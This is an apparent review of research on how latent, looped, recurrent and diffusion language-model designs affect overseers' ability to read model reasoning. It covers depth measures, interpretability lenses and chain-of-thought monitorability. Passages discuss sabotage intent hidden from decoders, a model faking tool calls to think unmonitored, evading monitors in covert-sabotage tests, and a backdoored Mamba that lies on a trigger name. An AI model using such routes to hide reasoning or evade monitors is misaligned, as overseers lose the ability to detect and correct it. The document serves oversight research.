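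The separation is weaker than it first appears. Latent reasoning doesn't have to look good to a reader, but training still pushes it toward whatever scores well, because rewarding an answer changes the computation that produced it. In designs that feed a vector straight back in as the next input, training can calculate how a small change in the vector would have affected the final result, and adjust each latent step directly. Picking a token from a list interrupts this calculation, so training on answers may shape latent reasoning more easily than written reasoning. If overseers built a decoder and trained the model against what it revealed, they would repeat Google's accident in a form that was harder to notice.

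Labs can also try to separate a model's reasoning from its output while keeping both in text. Basing the penalty only on the output seems to have been enough in Google's comparison run. A more elaborate proposal from Daniel Kokotajlo and others, called Shoggoth, Face and Paraphraser, has one model do the reasoning and a second write the answer. Graders see only the second model's answer, so their preferences put no direct pressure on the first model. A third model rewords the reasoning along the way to remove any hidden code. The best evidence against this approach is Pachocki's observation that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is getting harder to keep private reasoning separate from graded output.

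As for decoding, a latent step can certainly hold more. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, while its internal vectors contain 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each. The most that one step could carry is therefore

$$\log_2(50{,}257) \approx 15.6 \text{ bits for a token}, \qquad 768 \times 32 = 24{,}576 \text{ bits for a vector.}$$

These are upper limits, and a working model would use much less than the second allows. Still, when researchers at Meta trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors, it matched its ordinary performance on some tasks with a tenth to a third as many reasoning steps.

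A compact thought may not be readable. Ideally, researchers would train a translator on vectors paired with their correct meanings, but no such data exists. They could instead train it to guess the situation that produced each vector. Suppose a user asks two models for secure code, and one of them intends to sabotage it. Both vectors came from the same request, so the translator could score perfectly by translating both as "write secure code", without revealing the intent to sabotage, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

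A fair test of whether latent reasoning is safer would take two equally capable models, one reasoning in text and the other in vectors, apply the same pressure to their answers, and compare how often overseers caught planted misbehaviour. Without such a result, the possibility that latent reasoning is safer is a reason to study it in small models, but a poor reason to use it in a frontier model.

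### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are factual. Researchers can find out how long written reasoning stays useful, whether interpretability monitors overtake it by September 2027, and whether overseers can catch misbehavior in a model that reasons latently as reliably as in one that writes out its reasoning. They can compare the damage from training and from architecture by changing one and holding the other fixed. Another factual question is whether a lab would lose its influence by accepting a somewhat weaker model, but nobody can run a clean experiment on that.

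People could agree on all of this and still choose differently. Suppose roon and Greenblatt both thought there was a 50% chance of good interpretability monitors within a year. A lab that adopted an opaque design now would then face even odds of a period in which it could not tell what its models were doing. Whether a better model justifies that risk is a judgment that the people exposed to it may make differently from the people selling the model. People could also disagree about whether a lab must show that it can oversee a design before adopting it, or critics must show that it can't. Shavit never disputed that chain-of-thought monitoring will eventually fail, but disagrees with Achiam about how much anyone should rely on it before then.

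## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can hide

A lab that wants to consider readability when choosing a design needs a way to compare designs before training them. It can use opaque serial depth, the measure introduced earlier. This measure is based on a result from theoretical computer science about what a network with a fixed number of layers can do.

### Why long reasoning has to go through text

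Suppose a model is given a description of how five cups in a row are shuffled several times, and must work out where each cup ends up. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can note the arrangement after each shuffle, as a person would. If it answers without writing, it has only a fixed number of layers to work with. A longer series of shuffles then gives it more numbers to process in parallel, but no more sequential steps.

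*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If they can also write $T$ steps of reasoning, they can solve any problem that a circuit of size $T$ can solve.

That result is about what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for every transformer, however it was trained. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any constant-depth circuit can reach. If someone replaces a model's reasoning with filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling. In a version of the shuffling task with 60 possible arrangements, the ceiling for long inputs is no better than guessing.

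He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on tasks of this kind with 8 to 128 steps. The models that learned to write their reasoning solved tasks of every length, but dropped to guessing when the researchers erased it. Models without written reasoning solved only short tasks, though deeper models handled longer ones than shallow models did. On two sets of maths problems, open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers erased their reasoning. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the tokens was as damaging as erasing the reasoning. The maths results are weaker evidence that the writing was necessary, because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems without it. A model that has learned to reason in text may fail without it on a problem that another model could solve silently.

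The theorem applies when the input is long compared with the model's depth. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so in principle 128 shuffles need only seven rounds. A frontier model with dozens of layers could do a lot of work this way, and the theorem doesn't give the input length at which a particular model runs out of layers. It also doesn't rule out a private code in the written tokens.

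### The longest unread path

Counting layers is the obvious way to measure depth, but it isn't clear what counts as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simpler one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by borrowing a measure called circuit depth. They treat the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it. Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the depth of the network is the depth of the shallowest one:

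$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The definition excludes circuits vastly larger than the network, because a table listing the right output for every input would make any network look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points. An ordinary transformer can write for hours without its opaque serial depth exceeding the depth of a single forward pass, because each token is a readable point. This matters for safety because many harmful plans take a lot of sequential thought. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, so a model with low opaque serial depth should struggle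 to plan at length without writing anything down.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The algorithm starts at each readable point and follows the calculation, adding up the steps until it reaches another readable point. The largest total is the bound. A sum of $n$ numbers counts as $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, because gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

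Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes four: one to multiply, two to add four products, and one for the activation function. The output takes three, for a total of nine.

They calculated upper bounds on depth by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The bounds are 4,490 for the 1B version and 11,662 for the 27B version. The larger model has roughly 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. They also wrote a calculator that computes bounds from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts.

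The calculator gave an opaque depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues inferred that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. But they evaluated the mixture-of-experts model, which had only 28 layers, on 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* later reported the opposite pattern for Gemma 4. At the same length of text, the calculator gave 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for a larger dense version. Part of that gap may come from how engineers wrote the code, since the calculator measures an implementation. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that using experts reduces opaque depth.

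### Redwood Research's formula

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Redwood Research published a stricter version on its blog in September 2026, and later as a paper. This version counts only outputs that meet the three conditions described earlier, which Redwood calls natural-language-rooted nodes. Redwood separately states that these conditions rule out training that treats the tokens as continuous values and adjusts them through the calculations that follow, because small adjustments of that kind could give the tokens meanings no human would recognise.

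The resulting measure is called NLS depth. Its gates are more powerful than DeepMind's. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several simple steps can fit into one gate. A circuit may contain up to $10^{26}$ gates. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood Research gets a bound of 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model, so comparisons between designs have to use the same method for both.

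For a standard transformer in which each token can attend to the whole text, the approximate formula is

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token), and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up.

Most of the terms come from adding up long lists of numbers. Each layer contains four sums across the model's width, which give $4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$, and attention adds up contributions from the whole text, which gives $\lceil \log_2 S \rceil$. The 17 assumes typical proportions, with seven steps from sums inside attention heads of size 128, two from a feed-forward network four times as wide as the rest of the model, and eight from smaller operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the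 detailed figure of 1,954.

Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes $4 \times 13 + 17 + 17 = 86$ steps:

$$60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the hidden size would add only four steps per layer, or 240 in total, and doubling the length of the text would add 60. If the model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, its depth stays at 5,160, because an overseer can read each token.

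If the lab runs the whole stack four times before each token, the depth rises to 20,640. If the model instead takes a thousand latent reasoning steps, the depth is 5.16 million.

Redwood Research reports that no open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The four-loop model's depth is about a fifth above the open-weight limit, but with three loops it would be 15,480. The latent-reasoning model's depth is about 300 times that limit.

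Ordinary scaling would take a long time to produce such a jump. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that relationship holds and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Redwood Research expects depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A lab can double depth at once by running an existing stack of layers twice.

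### How different designs score

The table gives Redwood Research's assessment of the main alternatives. Mamba and DeltaNets replace some or all of a transformer's attention with a running state that summarises earlier text. COCONUT is Meta's method for continuous latent chain of thought.

| Design | What passes between readable points | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | A running state with a fast parallel form | Moderate increase |
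| DeltaNets, as in Kimi-K3 | A running state with a slower parallel form | Moderate increase, somewhat larger than Mamba's |
| Looped transformer | A token's vectors, sent through the layers again | Multiplies depth by the number of loops |
| COCONUT | The final vector, used as the next input | Multiplies depth by the number of latent steps |
| Token-only diffusion, as in LLaDA and Dream | Only drafts made of tokens, which count as readable | No substantial increase |
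| Latent diffusion, as in DiffusionGemma | Vectors that accompany each draft | Substantial increase with the number of revision steps |
| Opaque memory | Stored vectors that the model reads later | Grows with the longest chain of memories |
| Agents that communicate in latents | Vectors that one agent sends to another | Grows with the longest chain of messages |

Mamba's result comes from how it updates the unread state it carries through the whole text. A classic recurrent network must finish one update before starting the next, so its opaque depth grows with every token. Mamba's updates can be combined in pairs, and the results combined in pairs again, so 131,072 updates need about 17 rounds.

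The entry for looped transformers assumes that later loops for one token can't feed into earlier loops for the next. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (Baert, 2026) explains how that assumption can fail. Attention looks up numbers that the model has cached from earlier tokens. Huginn, the research model with up to 64 loops, has an option that saves memory by reusing slots in this cache. If the model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop then looks up that slot and gets the result of the previous token's sixth loop. This moves information from a late stage of the computation back to an early one without passing through text, and every further token can extend the chain. A rule that limited loops per token would therefore not limit the total depth, which grows with the length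 of the text.

For latent diffusion, the two research groups disagree about what to count. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 if nobody can read the vectors it passes between revisions, and 1.1 times if people can. The larger figure assumes 48 revision steps, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16. The Google DeepMind team found evidence that the vectors mostly contain guesses about the final tokens, which favours the lower figure. Redwood Research still classes the design as high-depth because the vectors never had a clear human meaning in pretraining. Its rule can be applied before a model is trained, but it can't account for later success in decoding the vectors.

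NLS depth is also a poor measure for groups of agents that already reason in latents. Their depth is high whether they write to each other in English or exchange vectors, but an overseer can at least read the English. Redwood Research therefore suggests also measuring the total computation done by models that are connected without readable text between them. This measure counts a thousand agents that exchange vectors as one large opaque system, but counts agents separately if they write to each other.

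### Does more depth mean more hidden reasoning?

Depth measures how much sequential work a design allows, so it is useful only if it is related to what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), by Dewi Gould and colleagues, estimates each model's no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning. Rauno Arike, a co-author, reports in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double this horizon.

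If that relationship held more widely, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold. Even a twofold increase in depth would then matter, although latent reasoning might bring a thousandfold one. But Arike cautions that the experiments on open-weight models had several confounders and that the team is not very confident in the precise number. He also expects extra loops to help less than extra layers, since a loop reuses the same weights.

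The team later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose depth OpenAI puts within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) concludes that its horizon is probably between eight minutes and an hour, compared with an estimated three minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests were too easy to give a reliable upper limit. The direct estimate was two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. A commenter objected that this assumption produced the upper limit, and that the data supported only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The increase over GPT-5.5 is better supported than its exact size, since Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Its results were very uneven, with 92% on one set of abstract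 puzzles and 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle.

Baert tested serial reasoning more directly by giving models long lists of small calculations, each depending on earlier results, and asking for the final value with no written working. The length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model and seven times GPT-4's. Astra was predicting some answers with statistical tricks, so Baert wrote versions that made these tricks much harder to use. Every model did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

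Baert concludes that the depth OpenAI reported is a poor guide to serial reasoning without text. That is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but the reason for the mismatch is unclear. Astra could contain hidden paths that OpenAI's figure leaves out, or training could have taught it to use the same depth much better. A fairer test of depth would vary the number of layers or loops while keeping the training fixed.

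### What depth leaves out

NLS depth doesn't measure whether training has made the text illegible or misleading. It also doesn't capture some training that moves reasoning out of the text. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to do in one forward pass several steps it used to write out, which hides more of its reasoning without changing its NLS depth.

Redwood considered requiring the text to stay legible, but a lab could not know before training whether its model would qualify, and might be tempted to train the reasoning to look like clean English. Another option, which also requires a trained model, is to have a second model reword the reasoning after each step. If performance stays the same, the original model probably isn't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

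Depth is meant to measure serial reasoning, so it leaves out hidden reasoning done in parallel. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, adding 500 meaningless filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. Filler lets an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel but adds hardly any serial steps. An architecture could therefore get better at hidden reasoning while its depth stayed almost the same.

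The measure can also overstate how much reasoning an architecture can hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each round of rescaling adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each operation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out a secret plan. Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition and suggests a better version might weigh each path by the amount of computation along it. Until the definition is fixed, a strict cap would need exceptions, and someone outside the lab would have to check them.

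Kimi-K3 is a harder case because its DeltaNet layers raise its depth and do carry information the model has learned to use. Redwood finds this somewhat concerning, but less so than a similar depth reached by stacking ordinary layers. These errors in the depth measure are small compared with the thousandfold increase from long latent reasoning, but they matter more when a lab is choosing between two designs whose depths differ by a factor of two.

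### How much depth is dangerous?

The best-known numerical threshold comes from Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. An AI counts as relying on text only if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or something similar. Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, with four in each layer. A forward pass of GPT-3 therefore takes about 400 operations, and the threshold equals about 250 passes.

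These units are much larger than Redwood's. The 60-layer model in the worked example uses 240 heavy operations per pass, so it would reach Roger's limit after about 416 passes, or an NLS depth of roughly 2.15 million. Looping four times would use less than 1% of that limit, and a thousand latent steps would use 240%.

Roger devised the limit for a forecasting question about what future AI systems would look like, and did not derive it from evidence about when hidden reasoning becomes dangerous. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a limit on that scale offers little protection. Arike quotes Irving as saying that the circuit complexity experts he has asked so far agree that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls the limit "a fake bound" if the depth is in the hundreds, which Arike takes to mean hundreds of layers.

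Irving's objection is stronger if the purpose is safety. The cup example shows how much a network can do in a few rounds by working in parallel, and the theorems about constant depth don't guarantee that any given model with 100 layers is harmless. His view also complicates comparisons with the 17,000 ceiling. A design below that ceiling is no deeper than models already in use, but those models may be deep enough to do some harmful planning silently.

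How much hidden reasoning a model needs also depends on what it is trying to do. Arike lowered his estimate after the Hugging Face incident, because a model that can fake tool calls doesn't have to work out a whole escape plan in one pass. It only needs enough hidden reasoning to devise the fake, which could then give it somewhere unmonitored to think. Arike also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. That would make a twofold increase look fairly modest, but the estimate relies on the same uncertain time horizons.

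*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues against a numerical limit on depth, because nobody has agreed on a maximum and labs keep their layer counts secret, so a lab can always claim to be under the limit. The essay proposes a taboo on any recurrence that doesn't pass through natural language. It compares this to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even those less powerful than some conventional bombs, because there would be no obvious place to stop once small ones were allowed. The rule is easier to state than a numerical limit, but like any ban on looping, it would prohibit some designs that are no more opaque than permitted ones.

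Looped models could help labs choose a numerical limit. Researchers can change the number of loops without changing the weights, so they could give one model the same sabotage tasks at two, four, eight and sixteen loops and measure how often monitors catch it. If detection fell sharply at some point, a lab would have a reason to set its limit below that point. If detection declined steadily, the lab would have to decide how many missed cases to accept.

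## Recurrent, looped and diffusion language models: what can be read inside them

Depth measures how much reasoning a design could hide, but researchers may still be able to decode some of that reasoning. Most attempts start with the logit lens, which takes a vector from partway through the model and applies the calculation that normally turns the final vector into token probabilities. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a small correction to the vector, learned separately for each layer, to bring the result closer to the model's final prediction. Both tools produce a list of likely tokens, and researchers then have to work out what the list shows about the model's reasoning.

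### Mamba and RWKV

RWKV, like Mamba, uses a running state instead of attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability tools made for transformers on both architectures and found that most worked.

The tuned lens transferred well to Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion weights and an RWKV model with 3 billion. Its predictions improved in later layers, as they do in transformers. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour, had modest effects. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either.

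The third test is the most relevant to oversight. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts that mentioned "Alice", where the models answered truthfully. The probes could still pick out the correct answer in the "Bob" prompts, even though the models' output was false. On hard questions, the better probes scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

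These tools transferred largely because Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream. The lenses and probes read that stream, not the running state. Paulo and colleagues showed that they could steer a model by changing its running state, but that is easier than finding out everything the state contains.

They also left out hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention. That limits how far the results apply today, because developers usually combine designs such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet with ordinary transformer layers, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. A hybrid keeps some information about earlier text in attention's token-by-token cache and some in a compressed running state, so an overseer who reads only one could miss what is in the other. More recent work on pure Mamba is encouraging. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*,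 researchers used activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs to see which ones matter, to find a circuit in Mamba already known from transformers.

### How Huginn works

Huginn is the small looped model mentioned earlier. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained it with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. Two ordinary layers, called the prelude, turn the prompt into vectors $e$. Four layers form the recurrent block $R$, which runs $r$ times. Two final layers, the coda $C$, turn the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token:

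$$s_0 = \text{random noise}, \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Each pass through the block receives the state from the previous pass along with the prompt's vectors. Earlier research found that supplying the prompt's vectors on every pass helps the loop settle on the same result whatever state it starts from. With 32 loops, a token goes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model stores only eight.

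During training, the software draws the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. The model therefore learns to reduce an average error over many loop counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_r \Pr(r)\, L_r$$

Here $L_r$ is the prediction error when the model stops after $r$ loops. Because training stops at varying points, the coda has to predict well from the state after 20 loops, or 30, or 45, so it must be able to decode each of those states. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, call this implicit deep supervision and consider it the plausible reason that Huginn's states are partly readable at every depth.

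The pressure is weaker on the first few states, because the loop rarely stops that early during training. It also applies only to information the coda uses to predict the next token. Other parts of the state could contain information that such a readout would not show.

### Decoding Huginn's loops

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, passed every intermediate state through the coda while Huginn answered 260 multiple-choice questions. They ran 30 loops and shuffled the four options 25 times for each question. On a question about how to classify starfish, the probability was spread fairly evenly at first, then moved to "fish", and finally to "echinoderm".

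Such switches occurred in 32% of cases with plausible wrong options, with one answer leading for at least three loops before another overtook it and stayed ahead to the end. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The probabilities also kept changing for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the model never settled on one.

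Cui and Ye interpret this as search followed by error correction. Cases where the leading answer switched were 34% more accurate than the others, but they may have involved different kinds of questions. Nearly half of the switches also ended on a wrong answer. Still, the trajectories show which answer was ahead at each loop, and an overseer could log that.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had found little sign of intermediate steps in the same model, Huginn. They gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If the loops worked through the sum in order, 6 should have become likely before 7. In 67 problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank, and the final result ranked higher from the start, although the order reversed at around the sixth loop in most cases. Huginn may also be too weak for this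 to be a good test. It solved less than 5% of a set of school maths problems without written reasoning, however many loops it ran, and about 25% with it.

Lu and colleagues also found that the result depended on the lens. The logit lens decoded the output of the fourth recurrent layer as words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda decoded the same vector as digits. At the first recurrent layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda produced general words such as "answer". An overseer with the wrong lens could mistake a meaningful state for noise. Cui and Ye avoid this problem by applying the coda to the state at the end of each loop, where it works. But their questions only required the model to choose between options in the prompt, so their results don't show that Huginn works through a problem in steps.

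### Ouro and other looped models

Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, normally runs its whole stack of layers four times. Its training explicitly requires a next-token prediction at the end of each loop, which Huginn's training encourages only indirectly. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), a state from Ouro can go straight to the model's normal output step, whereas a state from Huginn has to go through the coda first.

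Wang and Reid compared the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro with Huginn and an ordinary 27-billion-weight transformer. At the ends of Ouro's loops, where training made the model readable, the logit lens's top token matched the token that the model went on to produce 64% to 71% of the time, but only 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop. The figure for Huginn was 15% to 25% throughout the recurrent block.

They also used a more powerful tool, the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to one vector affect a later vector, averages the result over many texts, and uses that average to translate the earlier vector into the later one's terms. They tried it on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro's first loop, the lens gave words such as "boots" and "footwear". By the second loop it gave "Italy", which was not in the prompt. An overseer would want to see unwritten intermediate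 steps like this.

When Wang and Reid aimed the Jacobian lens at Ouro's final output, it returned punctuation for the first three loops, even though lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed that "Italy" had been present since the second loop. In Huginn, the lens worked across only about two loops at a time, but lenses from different loops were almost identical, so a lens made for one loop could be reused for the others.

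In another experiment, Wang and Reid tested whether Huginn builds up a long chain of reasoning inside the loop. Partway through, they replaced the prompt's vectors with those from a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 tests, the final answer matched the new prompt, even when the swap came as late as the twelfth of 16 loops. Huginn seems to keep recalculating its conclusions from the prompt and to retain little for more than about two loops. This is reassuring about Huginn but less informative about Ouro, which takes in the prompt only once.

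Correcting a looped model may be harder than reading it. When Wang and Reid changed a concept in one of Ouro's loops, the next loop tended to restore the original concept, so they had to repeat the change in every remaining loop.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* covers a wider range of models. In six of the eight, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were final after the first loop. Huginn was much slower, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to settle 90% of its answer tokens. In the same six models, 73% to 88% of the change in output probabilities came after the top token had stopped changing. A log of top tokens would miss all of this later change, though part of it was just growth in the top token's lead. The study also found that attention heads kept much the same roles from loop to loop, so researchers probably don't need a new description of each head for every loop.

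Researchers can probe hidden states for information other than tokens. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes on Ouro's hidden states predicted, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. Probes trained on one version of Ouro also worked on related versions without retraining.

Extra loops may also make the written reasoning less informative. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the same Ouro weights with four, six and eight loops. A similar experiment could help a lab choose a cap on loops. On some tasks the prompt contained a suggested answer, and a monitor judged whether the written reasoning disclosed that the model had relied on it. In stress tests where the model was instructed to conceal this, the smaller Ouro's score on logic questions fell from 77.9%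 with four loops to 41.8% with eight. It fell less on science and engineering questions and stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

Changes in accuracy don't seem to explain the decline. However, Ouro was trained with four loops, so eight is outside its normal range, and a model trained with eight might behave differently. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable.

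### COCONUT: reasoning without tokens

COCONUT feeds vectors back into itself in place of written reasoning steps. A marker begins this latent reasoning, and a second marker returns the model to ordinary text for the answer. The latent reasoning lasts for a set number of steps, which was six in the main experiments on decoding. Training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors one at a time.

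In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied COCONUT and a related method, CODI, in two small models, GPT-2 with 124 million weights and a version of Llama with about a billion. They first tested whether the models needed their latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without them. The steps were therefore mostly unnecessary for these puzzles, although an earlier explanation held that COCONUT solved them by using the steps to explore many paths at once. Someone who decoded the steps might have produced a convincing account of reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

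The steps did matter on school maths problems. One problem was to find the total time someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to COCONUT's vectors and found 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps in the written solution.

They automated this by searching the ten most likely tokens at each step for a complete known solution. When they let numbers from the question fill gaps, they found one in 93% of the problems that COCONUT on GPT-2 answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% for the other three combinations of method and model. Solutions borrowed from unrelated problems turned up 2% to 8% of the time, so searching many tokens does not alone explain the matches. When the model answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

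An overseer wouldn't normally know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover it without that knowledge. They proposed a calculation that could explain each decoded number, changed one input in the prompt, and checked whether the decoded number changed as predicted. For COCONUT on GPT-2, this produced a solution for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and 93% when only one in three had to. The rates fell by as much as 49 percentage points when COCONUT used the larger Llama model. CODI's rates changed by no more than 8 points, so model size alone may not explain the drop.

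Both methods learn from written solutions, which may explain why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, where that reasoning is less connected to natural language.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

The full-bandwidth transformer does learn to use latent feedback during pretraining, but keeps the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues form the next input from both the chosen token and the final vector, which an ordinary transformer discards:

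$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the previous final vector and $e_t$ represents the token just written. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned tables of weights, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the vector gets through.

COCONUT's latent steps leave an obvious gap in the transcript, whereas a full-bandwidth model writes what looks like a normal chain of thought while also passing along a second stream of information that is never written out. The largest test so far used a model with about a billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. In a smaller training run, latent feedback often led to shorter written reasoning, though the effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes chain-of-thought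 monitoring harder and suggest probes that read the hidden states directly, but they did not build or test such a monitor.

Their work does help investigators recreate a model's activations from a saved transcript. With an ordinary transformer, an investigator can do this by running the text through the model once. One pass isn't enough for a model that feeds vectors back into itself, because the transcript leaves those vectors out. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that three or four passes recovered the model's cache with an error of about 1%, and gave the same most likely next token 99.9% of the time. They tested this on only four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens, so it is unclear whether it would work on a transcript of an agent's work over several days.

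The same weights can also run without the feedback. After instruction tuning, one version solved 70.7% of school maths problems with feedback and 68.1% without it. A lab could switch the feedback off for sensitive work, or compare the two modes to see what stops appearing in the text when feedback is on.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block. At each step it keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and randomises the rest. For each position, it also passes the next step a blend of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another, so it still writes long answers one block at a time.

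The main transparency worry is that the vectors might carry more than a few likely tokens. To test this, the Google DeepMind team kept the tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the probabilities of all the others. Performance on coding, maths and science benchmarks did not fall. This is stronger evidence than decoding the vectors would have been, because it shows that the model can do without the information the decoder leaves out, at least on those benchmarks.

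The team used 800 user prompts to check what the remaining tokens were. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of them matched the final token at the same or a nearby position, or were similar in meaning to it. When the team kept the eight most likely tokens instead, many in the later steps did neither. These were probably noise, but the team could not rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

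Monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's written output as with that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model with the same base architecture. This supports the team's view that DiffusionGemma is mostly transparent, but the tests mostly used answers that spanned many canvases, where the model works much like an ordinary one. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved on the one available test of actual misbehaviour, so that test couldn't show whether a monitor would catch it.

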